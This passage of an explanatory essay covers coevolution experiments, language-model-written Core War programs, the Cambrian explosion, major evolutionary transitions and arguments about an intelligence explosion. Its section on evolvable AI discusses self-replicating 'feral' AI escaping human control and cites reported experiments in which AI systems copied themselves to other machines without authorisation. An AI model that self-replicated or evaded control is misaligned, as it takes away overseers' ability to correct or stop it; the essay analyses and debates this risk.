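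An ordinary arms race doesn't explain this result, because a parasite that could compute a host's function could infect it just as easily whether the function was simple or complex. Zaman and colleagues found that individual parasites often computed four or five functions, including some that few hosts still used. Hosts therefore couldn't escape by returning to an old function. They needed one that was new to the parasites, and once the simple functions had run out, it was usually more complex. When the researchers kept only one host and one parasite after each step, which removed the advantage of being able to infect earlier hosts, complexity rose no further than it did without parasites.

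They also separated the effect of parasites changing from the effect of parasites responding to their hosts. In one treatment, they froze the mixture of parasites at its state halfway through an earlier run. In another, they replayed the changes from an earlier run, so the parasites changed but didn't respond to the current hosts. In both cases the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts that coevolved with parasites. In the replays, 30 host populations eliminated their parasites, compared with 12 in the original runs, so surroundings that change without responding are evidently easier to overcome than surroundings that respond.

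Coevolution also improved the hosts' ability to evolve. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another in a single step were more than ten times as common in populations with parasites. Such a host can escape its parasites quickly, so its descendants are more likely to survive. This could make evolution speed itself up, since the population becomes better at producing useful variants. In these runs, though, complexity levelled off. When the researchers started with hosts that computed the hardest function, complexity fell to about the same level as in the original runs. The complexity scale also ended at five, so the experiment could not have shown unlimited growth.

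### Language models in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. Each warrior tries to crash the others, for instance by writing a fatal instruction where an opponent is about to read. Some warriors scatter such instructions through memory, some copy themselves, and some search for opponents before attacking.

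Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, had a language model write the warriors. In each round, the model proposed new programs and altered existing ones, and the algorithm kept the best program for each of many styles of play. This variety matters because the best way to produce a strong warrior may be to build on weak ones. Each round's champion then joined the opponents for the next round, with its code unchanged.

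For comparison, they first evolved warriors against 294 fixed opponents written by people. A warrior that the model wrote in a single attempt, without evolution, beat only 1.7% of these opponents on average. After 1,000 steps of evolution against each opponent, the evolved warriors together could beat 89% of them. But these warriors were specialists, like the viruses that had adapted to a fixed host, and each one beat or tied with only 28% of the opponents on average.

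Warriors became more general over successive rounds against earlier champions. Kumar and colleagues carried out 96 runs and tested the evolved warriors against 317 human-written ones that had played no part in the evolution. The average share of these opponents that a warrior could beat or tie with rose with the number of rounds. One evolved warrior beat 80% of its human-written opponents.

Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, although their code remained just as varied, but coevolving viruses diverged from one flask to another. A likely reason is that one general style works well against most opponents in Core War. The best warriors split into many simultaneous processes, and an opponent has to stop them all. A virus, however, has to fit the particular surface that its own host has evolved.

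Behaviour also changed less from round to round, partly because of the experiment's design. The newest champion is one of two opponents in round two but one of ten in round ten, so each new round changes the surroundings less. The rate of change declined roughly logarithmically, and Kumar and colleagues calculate that full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

When each new warrior faced only the previous champion, the runs produced many cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When new warriors faced the champions of the previous ten rounds, there were 77% fewer cycles. Such cycles make it hard to call a later warrior "better" than an earlier one. Lenski's experiment seems largely free of this problem, since hundreds of contests in one of his populations showed no significant cycles. A single fitness curve therefore makes more sense for his bacteria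 than for warriors that faced only the previous champion.

The language model supplies variation with some foresight, because it uses the rules to try to improve the code. This probably helps a great deal, since most random changes to a program break it. But in preliminary tests, larger models did not perform significantly better than GPT-4.1 mini, the small model that Kumar and colleagues used. The model also received no information about how its warriors had fared in battle. It did not change during the experiment, so improvements in the warriors could not improve the system that wrote them. The experiment therefore leaves out the feedback loop that matters for AI systems that do AI research.

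Individual battles are chaotic, and a small change in the code can reverse the result. But average performance can still be partly predicted from the code. A simple statistical model given only a warrior's code could account for about 46% of the variation in how many human-written opponents the warrior beat or tied with.

### Richer broth and new niches

None of these populations can enlarge its own supplies. Lenski's bacteria get the same amount of glucose each day however well they use it, resources flow into Avida at a constant rate, and Core War's memory has a fixed size. In the equation dx/dt = k·x·y, y includes the external supply, which researchers have kept from rising with x. The experiments are good evidence that opponents can speed up evolution without causing runaway growth, but they can't rule it out where improvement brings in more resources.

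Researchers can add the resources themselves, however. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues gave bacteria and viruses more nutrients, then compared bacteria and viruses from the same and from different times. Coevolution shifted from fluctuation towards escalation. The likely reason, according to *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, is that richer broth supports denser populations and makes resistance less harmful to the bacteria's fitness. These results support the claim by Vermeij and Roopnarine that escalation resumes when organisms have more energy. But the supply has to be fairly steady. When researchers switched populations rapidly between rich and poor broth, useful mutations spread less easily and the arms race was more limited.

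Extra opponents can have a similar effect. In *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification*, Betts, Gray and colleagues exposed bacteria to several kinds of virus at once. This shifted the race from fluctuation to escalation, and the bacteria evolved faster and became more resistant. A growing food supply or new opponents could therefore postpone the slowdown that Hall and colleagues observed, perhaps repeatedly.

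New niches are harder to provide than food, because somebody has to decide in advance what kinds of niche are possible. The citrate in Lenski's flasks was an exception, since nobody had planned it as food, but it had been there from the first day. The program POET is designed to create niches by evolving the surroundings too. It generates obstacle courses and simulated walkers that learn to cross them, and a walker trained on one course may be good at another. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Rui Wang and colleagues reported that the original version gradually produced fewer new challenges because its courses could vary in only a few ways. A version with a much wider range of possible courses kept producing new challenges for longer, but the programmers had supplied that range, rather than evolution inside the system.

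## The Cambrian explosion and the major evolutionary transitions

Life on Earth has produced new niches for more than three billion years without a programmer to supply them. One of the two main candidates for a sharp break in its evolution is the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appear in the fossil record within a geologically short time. The other is a small set of events, such as the origin of complex cells, that changed what reproduces as a unit.

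### How fast the first animals evolved

Most modern animal groups appeared between 540 and 520 million years ago, according to the University of Adelaide's *Biologists measure evolution's Big Bang* (2013). Darwin saw this as a serious difficulty for his theory that change accumulates in small steps. In *Rates of phenotypic and genomic evolution during the Cambrian explosion*, Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe (2013) estimated how fast evolution must have been. They inferred how much anatomy and genes had changed along each branch of the family tree of arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans, and divided that change by the time the branch lasted to get a rate.

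Form evolved about four times as fast during the Cambrian explosion as in later periods, and genes about 5.5 times as fast. The California Academy of Sciences puts the rate of genetic change at 0.117% per million years. In The Conversation's *Evolution's big bang explained and it's slower than predicted*, Lee calls the increase relatively minor and says it lasted 20 to 30 million years. At four times the usual rate, form changes as much in 25 million years as it otherwise would in 100 million. Yale Scientific reports that the rates stay high even if the start of the explosion is moved back to 650 million years ago.

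*Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to animals in general, using 203 genes and 2,232 anatomical features. The researchers found that rates of evolution had already risen during the Ediacaran, the period before the Cambrian. Genes changed fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran, and anatomy around its end, 539 million years ago. Peak rates were generally about ten times the background level, but the branch leading to the arthropods reached about 90 times the average. Guo and colleagues conclude that there was no explosion in the rate of evolution specific to the Cambrian. New features evolved first, and the number of species and ways of life grew later.

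A tenfold rise over 40 million years averages about 6% per million years. The rise looks more sudden in the fossil record because soft bodies rarely fossilise and several groups evolved hard skeletons at about the same time.

Even the several-fold increase may be partly an illusion. Suppose 100 groups start with one species each, and in each round every species either splits in two or dies out, with equal probability. After one round, about 50 groups are left with two species each. The total number of species is about the same, but every surviving group has doubled. Biologists who study living animals see only the groups that survived, so they should expect rapid early growth even if nothing unusual happened. *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* re-examines the arthropod results with this bias in mind. The explanation works only if lineages that split more often also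 change faster, and the evidence for that is mixed.

The slowdown after the explosion is also doubtful. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers choose species for these trees to resolve the oldest branching points. About 63% of the lineages in their tree arose between 600 and 500 million years ago. The later branches are therefore few and long, and a long branch averages out any short burst of fast evolution. Guo and colleagues trust the early rise but have "no confidence" in the apparent decline. If later rates were higher than they look, the explosion was less exceptional.

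These data are too coarse to show whether evolution accelerated itself more than proportionally. Guo and colleagues grouped their rates into ten-million-year intervals, and some of the older intervals contained only one or two branches. Curves with exponents of 1 and 2 would both fit the data.

### Oxygen, predators and developmental genes

One group of explanations starts with the environment. Active hunters need more oxygen than animals that sit still and filter water, and on today's sea floor, carnivorous worms are scarce where oxygen is very low. If oxygen in the sea rose past some level late in the Ediacaran, it could have made predation possible. Prey would then have benefited from shells, burrows and better senses, and predators from ways around them, as in the escalation between species that Vermeij and Roopnarine describe. In this account, rising oxygen triggered the explosion, and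 coevolution produced most of the change that followed.

Another explanation is that animals first needed the genes that control how a body develops. Flies and mice use related sets of genes to lay out the body from head to tail, so their common ancestor must have had such genes too. These genes made complex bodies possible, but they were in place before the Cambrian, so they can't explain the timing of the explosion on their own.

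Guo and colleagues tested some of these ideas by sorting the features in their data by function. Features of development and reproduction began evolving faster first, while the rates for feeding and movement peaked close to the start of the Cambrian. This order fits the view that animals evolved new ways of building bodies before new ways of using them. It is weaker evidence against predation than it may seem, because predators must evolve jaws before they can affect prey. The researchers say that most of the rate increases don't help to choose between explanations, and they did not test the role of oxygen.

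Animals also changed the conditions in which they evolved. Burrowers let water and oxygen into the seabed, and animals may have helped to aerate the water above it. In the equation dx/dt = k·x·y, y is the support each animal got from its surroundings, and it may have risen with x, as runaway growth requires. But ocean chemistry changes slowly, and nobody has measured this feedback well enough to estimate an exponent.

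Whatever triggered the Cambrian explosion, the animals of the early Cambrian evolved by the same rules as earlier animals. Individuals reproduced and passed on their genes, and some did better than others.

### Changes in what reproduces

In their 1995 book, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major evolutionary transitions, events that changed the rules of evolution. They identified the transitions by changes in how organisms store and pass on information. They also noted that entities that could reproduce independently before a transition could often reproduce only as parts of a larger whole afterward. Five of their examples illustrate these changes.

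| Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| separate genes | chromosomes | linked genes are copied together |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA genes and protein enzymes | storage of information became separate from its use |
| a bacterium and its host cell | the complex (eukaryotic) cell | host and guest reproduce together |
| single cells | animals, plants and fungi | most cells of a body leave no descendants |
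| primate groups | human societies | language passes on knowledge without genes |

A transition has to overcome a conflict. A cell that spends energy on its group leaves fewer descendants than neighbours that don't, even if the group as a whole does better. Suppose half of all cells are cooperators, and each cell leaves 1 descendant plus 2 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.5 if it cooperates.

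| How groups form | Descendants per cooperator | Descendants per cheat | Cooperators' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| every group is half cooperators, half cheats | 1.5 | 2 | 43% |
| each group grows from a single cell | 2.5 | 1 | 71% |

The costs and benefits are the same in both rows. In the second row, all cells in a group are copies of one founder, so cheats have no cooperators to exploit and selection acts only between groups. This is probably one reason why most animals begin life as a single fertilised egg. Cheating cells still arise by mutation during an animal's life, resulting in cancer, but ordinary tumours die with the body.

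Let F be the share of cooperators in the average cooperator's group minus their share in the average cheat's group. F is 0 in the first row, 1 in the second, and between 0 and 1 in intermediate cases. Cooperators leave more descendants than cheats if 2F is greater than 0.5, or F is greater than 0.25. If F rises from 0.24 to 0.26, the cooperators eventually win instead of the cheats. A gradual change in how groups form can therefore reverse the direction of evolution. The reversal is slow because selection is weak near the threshold. At F = 0.26, cooperators that start at 1% of the population need a few hundred generations to reach half.

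Once the parts can no longer reproduce alone, the transition is hard to reverse. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that releases energy from food, has lost most of its genes or passed them to the cell's nucleus. After a transition, evolution can act on features that didn't exist before, such as how many kinds of cell a body has and where each kind goes. An observer who had recorded only how fast single cells divide could not have measured these features, let alone predicted them.

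Biologists have since objected that the original list mixes different things. Human language, for example, did not turn people into parts of a larger organism that reproduces as a whole. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute and includes a stricter definition that counts only "the emergence of a new population of evolutionary individuals", which excludes language but includes complex cells and ant colonies. For the question of a technological singularity, it seems unwise to drop the older idea of new forms of inheritance altogether, because language lets people learn from those who aren't their parents and pass on what they discovered last week, so culture can change far faster than genes.

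### How evolvability evolves

Some transitions also changed evolvability. Sexual reproduction, another transition on the 1995 list, can combine useful mutations from different lineages in one descendant. Without it, those mutations would compete, as they do in Lenski's bacteria.

How a body develops also affects which variations selection can act on. In the 1990s, researchers switched on a single gene in parts of a fruit fly where it is normally off, and eyes grew on the fly's legs and wings. One gene can thus trigger the growth of a whole working organ. If an eye in a new place required thousands of separate mutations, it would almost never arise for selection to act on.

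It is less obvious how selection could favour evolvability, because benefits that a mutation may bring to later descendants can't help it spread now. But a mutation that increases evolvability can spread if the surroundings keep changing and the lineages that adapt slowly keep dying out. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey required bacteria to switch back and forth between two ways of growing. They replaced lineages that failed to switch in time with copies of successful ones. Some lineages evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that is easily miscopied, which made the needed mutations up to about 10,000 times as frequent. Zaman's coevolving parasites had a similar effect on their hosts in Avida.

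Better evolvability should help a lineage evolve still better evolvability. If each useful change adds a fixed amount to the rate of later useful changes, progress is exponential, with a feedback exponent of 1. A finite-time singularity would need the additions themselves to grow. The supply of useful variation is also limited, because most mutations do harm and a very high mutation rate across the genome destroys what selection has built, as in Eigen's problem of copying errors. The bacteria avoided this by raising the mutation rate at one site only. Mutations there switch them quickly between two old ways of growing, which helps with a change their lineage has met many times before but is of little use against a new virus.

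Organisms can also acquire variation from other organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* gives the example of bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages. The evolvability of such bacteria depends partly on what their neighbours have already evolved.

### Events that happened only once

In biology, the cell biologist Christian de Duve used the word "singularity" for events or properties that are unique in the history of life, such as the single common ancestor of everything alive today. His usage does not involve acceleration, but it is relevant here because people often take uniqueness as a sign that an event was improbable and so could not have been foreseen.

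Image-forming eyes are at the other extreme, having evolved perhaps 40 times. In 2006 Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists had called unique with 55 that had evolved more than once. The supposedly unique ones were much older on average. Vermeij thinks it more likely that evidence of other origins has disappeared than that early evolution was less repeatable. For three innovations that had evolved repeatedly in molluscs, he found that between 28% and 71% of the origins had left groups of five or fewer living species. If groups that small had arisen two billion years ago and died out, nobody would know about them.

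An innovation can also remain unique because the first lineage to acquire it hinders the others. Mills and colleagues suggest that our ancestors may have "pulled up the ladder" on human intelligence by driving out other lineages with similar abilities. Whether modern humans caused the extinction of the Neanderthals is still disputed. Molecules with an exponent above 1 have the same advantage from being common, and it lets the first arrival determine the outcome even if several others would soon have followed.

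In an older counter-argument, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler reasoned that a trait that depends on many genes is unlikely to vanish from a lineage without leaving traces in its descendants. This may be true for lineages with living descendants, but it doesn't apply to those without any.

### Hard steps

The idea that humans depend on a few very unlikely events goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who asked in 1983 why we appeared so late. The Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years, and humans evolved about halfway through that time. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution needs to produce observers should be similar to the lifetime of a star. He proposed that evolution normally needs far longer, because it has to pass through one or more "hard steps", and that on the rare planets where observers do appear, they appear late.

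If n steps must happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance per year, the chance that all have happened by time t is proportional to t^n. Doubling the time makes success 2^n times as likely, so successes tend to come late in the period available. When all the steps do happen within that period, the last one comes, on average, after a fraction n/(n + 1) of it. For one hard step that fraction is one half, which is why Carter settled on one or two. Later models of the Earth's climate suggest that complex life has only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, so humans appeared after roughly 70 to 80% of the time available, and between two and five steps fit better.

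On this model, the steps should also be evenly spaced on average, however hard each one was. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest.

The gaps in this list are roughly even, whereas those in the milestone lists shrink from billions of years to decades. The apparent pace therefore depends on whether one selects rare preconditions of human life or important events. The even spacing is not strong evidence for hard steps either, because it is slightly more regular than the model predicts. Four gaps placed at random, as the model implies, would differ by a factor of three or less only about one time in ten.

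Mills and colleagues suggest a different explanation for our late arrival, in which there were no hard steps and each new kind of organism evolved fairly soon after the Earth became suitable for it. Animals, for instance, had to wait for enough oxygen. Microbes began releasing oxygen more than two billion years before the Cambrian, but it built up very slowly in the air and the sea. If they are right, the planet's slow response to life set the pace of evolution. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model, only proposed a testable alternative.

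*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older view, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of why we have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. That argument depends on how surprising the silence is. Mills and colleagues reply that most researchers who search for signals aren't surprised, since they have searched so little of the sky.

The two models differ on whether a transition can be forecast. If a transition is a hard step, its date is close to random, and nothing in the earlier record shows that it is near. If it depends on environmental conditions, an observer who knew what the organisms needed could watch oxygen rise and expect a transition. A unique event can therefore be predictable in principle, and we can't infer which model fits it from the fact that it happened only once.

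### When a transition counts as a discontinuity

An evolutionary transition counts as a discontinuity only if a change in what reproduces, or in how information is inherited, makes the old growth law stop working. The Cambrian explosion was a steep stretch rather than a discontinuity, because evolution sped up but followed the same rules. The origins of complex cells and of animals with many kinds of cell probably were discontinuities. The appearance of the first bacterium in Lenski's flasks that could eat citrate was also a discontinuity, but not a transition, because its descendants reproduced as before.

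The test doesn't measure how fast a transition happens. The oldest fossils of complex cells are about 1.65 billion years old, but the oldest that clearly belong to the group containing all living complex cells date from about 1.05 billion years ago. Researchers don't know when the transition was complete, which could have been during that interval or even before it. A change in the rules of evolution may therefore take hundreds of millions of years. The early stages can be much quicker. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported that within 60 days, normally single-celled yeast had evolved into clusters that reproduced as clusters. The researchers had selected the cells that sank fastest in each tube. The resulting clusters were still far simpler than animals.

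For the transition to be abrupt as well, the new kind of individual must spread before others can adapt to it. Whether it spreads fast enough depends on the generation time of whatever it replaces, or on the time the surroundings need to respond. A million years is sudden for ocean chemistry but not for bacteria, which go through billions of generations in that time.

### Whether AI is such a transition

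In April 2026 Szathmáry, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI might lead to a new major transition. Their paper *Evolvable AI* describes AI systems whose components and learning rules undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and those that spread best become common. The researchers fear the ecosystem scenarios most.

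The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that AI programs would probably evolve quickly. An animal can't pass on what it learned and has to wait for lucky mutations, whereas a program could copy what it had learned into its successors and also improve them by design. Such programs wouldn't need great intelligence to do harm, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. Trying to eradicate them would select for those best at escaping, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

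The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued against an earlier version of this worry by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they accept that AI systems vary and that people select among them, but they compare this to the domestication of animals, in which breeders favour docility. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI still meets that condition. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would be a grave danger if it went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

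Müller and his co-authors object that the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Breeders selected cows for milk and dogs for their coats, neither of which helps an animal escape, but companies select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is a poor guide to systems that can write software and use a network.

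They also disagree about what happens when thousands of people copy and modify AI models that anyone can download. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry points out that thousands of separate farmers bred crops and dogs too, with no central plan, and that even someone who breeds an AI to attack computers is choosing it for a human purpose. This seems right by definition, but it offers limited reassurance, because a program chosen for its ability to spread and avoid detection already has much of what it would need to survive without its breeder.

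In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines without authorisation. They concede that this isn't yet a result of evolution, but say it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario. They add that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare and catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders chose dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, so in practice they disagree mostly about how close the danger is.

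A transition in the strict sense requires copies to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and those differences must affect how many further copies are made. Feral AI that met these conditions would be a new population of evolving individuals, even if it never dominated humans. Earlier transitions didn't usually eliminate what came before. Bacteria, for example, are still thriving. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators should measure how evolvable an AI system and its surroundings are, since the line between AI that is bred and AI that evolves in an ecosystem is hard to enforce without such a measure.

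A different kind of transition would join people and AI. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing mutual dependence could turn the two into a single evolutionary individual. Rainey continues the argument in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this possible transition with the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cell. The comparison isn't exact, because the microbe that became the mitochondrion was a free-living bacterium, whereas AI began as a human product.

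According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation for selection to act on the combination. At present they hardly do. A woman's children don't inherit the AI model she uses, and when they grow up they get whatever is on sale, just as their neighbours do. Dependence alone isn't enough to make people and AI a single individual, since people have long depended on fire and wheat without forming one with them.

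The two scenarios would also run at very different speeds. Suppose a new type starts at 1% of the population and leaves 10% more descendants per generation than the old one. It would make up half the population after 48 generations. That would take seven weeks for programs that copy themselves once a day, but about 1,300 years for families that pass on their AI along with their genes, which is long enough for laws, schools and the AI itself to change many times.

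## The argument that AI could speed up its own improvement

AI programs could improve quickly, even if they never reproduced by themselves, if people let them do the research that produces better AI. Better programs would do better research, so each improvement would help produce the next. The Core War experiment did not include this feedback loop. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and on what else the research needs.

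### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once people set a good enough machine to design a better one. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Several years later, in the paper that made the idea famous, Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

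A machine could surpass every individual human designer and still be unable to design anything better than itself, because a whole team built it with the help of computers and published research. The machine would have to outdo the team working with those resources. Even if it did, the argument for self-improvement doesn't establish how large the next improvement would be or how long it would take.

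The philosopher David Chalmers set out the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
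3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++, unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and his examples include war, legal bans and lack of interest. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each later step.

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The second premise requires an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, since a more exact copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. A learning algorithm probably is extendible.

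The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that every gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

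Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he suspects that a 10% gain in one generation would lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next. As evidence, he compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks a fairly small advantage in design ability enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both replies seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

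Proportional gains also aren't enough for a finite-time singularity, because if each generation takes equally long to design, growth is exponential, with a feedback exponent of 1. Chalmers reaches infinity by adding a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AI designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out the infinity. A more immediate difficulty is that faster computers speed up the designers but not the factories that make the chips.

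He also concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, because it may work on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of the same scale. His solution is to replace intelligence with any capacity, such as programming ability, for which systems with more of it can create systems with more still. But an explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only to the extent that other abilities rose with it.

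### An equation for research

Economists have an equation that replaces the proportionality thesis with two numbers. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·L^λ

Here A is the level of technology and L is research effort. The equation leaves out a constant that sets the overall pace. For AI, A can stand for software efficiency, meaning how much a given set of chips can do with the software. The number λ measures how much adding researchers helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time get in each other's way or discover the same things. The number β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, the feedback exponent is 1 − β, so percentage growth slows whenever β is above zero.

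If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The right-hand side then becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the feedback exponent is 1.1. Each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. With λ = 0.4 instead, the exponent is 0.9, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before, and A never becomes infinite. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, though. If the first doubling takes a year, the third takes about ten months in the first case and fourteen in the second.

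The equation also allows a sudden increase in speed that does not depend on λ exceeding β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run vastly more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If research effort rises a thousandfold and λ = 0.4, progress becomes about 16 times as fast. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, but the first ten together take less time than a single doubling took before the increase. This would be a regime change without a runaway, because a new source of researchers would have replaced the old one. If automation came gradually, the increase in speed would be gradual too.

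*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same equation to technology in general. In its scenario, research effort grows about fivefold a year for a decade, or nearly ten million times in total. Technology becomes only about 50 times as productive, but that gain would take more than 300 years at the usual rate. The paper also considers a variant in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of research effort and ideas don't get harder to find. If AI supplied the effort, growth would be proportional to A times the logarithm of A, which is Ord's example of faster-than-exponential growth without a finite-time singularity.

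### Falling research productivity

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known evidence on β in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it, and found that it had fallen in almost every field they examined. Computer chips kept improving at the same rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies increased their research effort 18-fold. Across the US economy, research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015 without any lasting rise in productivity growth.

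One of Thorstad's main objections to the singularity is that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are made. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are warier and swim deeper. In the 1950s, companies brought more than forty new drugs to market per billion dollars of research, but in the 2000s they brought fewer than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from who works on them.

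He is right that β is above zero, but runaway growth is impossible only if β is at least as large as λ, and the figures for chips suggest that it is smaller. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times. When growth is steady, the ratio of transistor doublings to research doublings equals λ/β, so λ was about five times β. According to the equation, chip technology would have had runaway growth if the number of effective researchers had risen in proportion to the number of transistors.

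The distinction affects one of Thorstad's arguments against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the effort applied to improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. His runaway scenario requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises, and he cites steady progress in computing as support. Thorstad answers that the eighteen-fold increase in effort shows recalcitrance rising. But that increase is in the effort needed for each *doubling*, whereas Bostrom's formula uses the effort for each added unit. Since chips gained transistors about three million times as fast at the end of the period, the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Bostrom was wrong to assume constant effort, but correcting this doesn't reverse his conclusion about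 hardware.

λ/β varies widely across other fields. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Bloom and his colleagues' data imply about 0.32 for the American economy, and that its own replication gave 0.25. Both are below the threshold of 1, so an AI that had to advance the whole economy by itself would probably slow down. The best software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed change. These data give an estimate of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value of 1 is quite possible. Epoch AI's central estimates for computer vision and three other kinds of software are above 1, but each uses a single average growth rate and none is clearly different from 1.

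### Whether better computers mean better researchers

Another of Thorstad's objections fits the chip figures better. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that the computing power used for chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling had grown exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

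Defenders of the singularity had considered this possibility themselves. In the late 1990s, Vinge replied to commentators on his idea in an exchange organised by the economist Robin Hanson. He imagined someone in 2050 explaining why no singularity had happened. The most likely reason, he thought, was that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and said he wasn't claiming it was true. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls a similar case the "intelligence fizzle". In this case, an AI invests 1,000 units of work in itself and gains the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.91 units. If it invests those 6.91 units as well, its total return rises by less than 0.01 units.

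A straight line on a performance chart doesn't show that this is happening, because some scales, such as Elo ratings in chess, are logarithmic. The relevant scale for AI research is how much research a system can do, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts measure.

Another reply is that the amount of research can grow even if AI doesn't become more intelligent. With twice the computing power, a company can run twice as many copies of the same program. In Kremer's model, more copies have the same effect as more people. But copies of one program are likely to produce the same ideas, so λ may be lower for them than for the same number of people with varied training.

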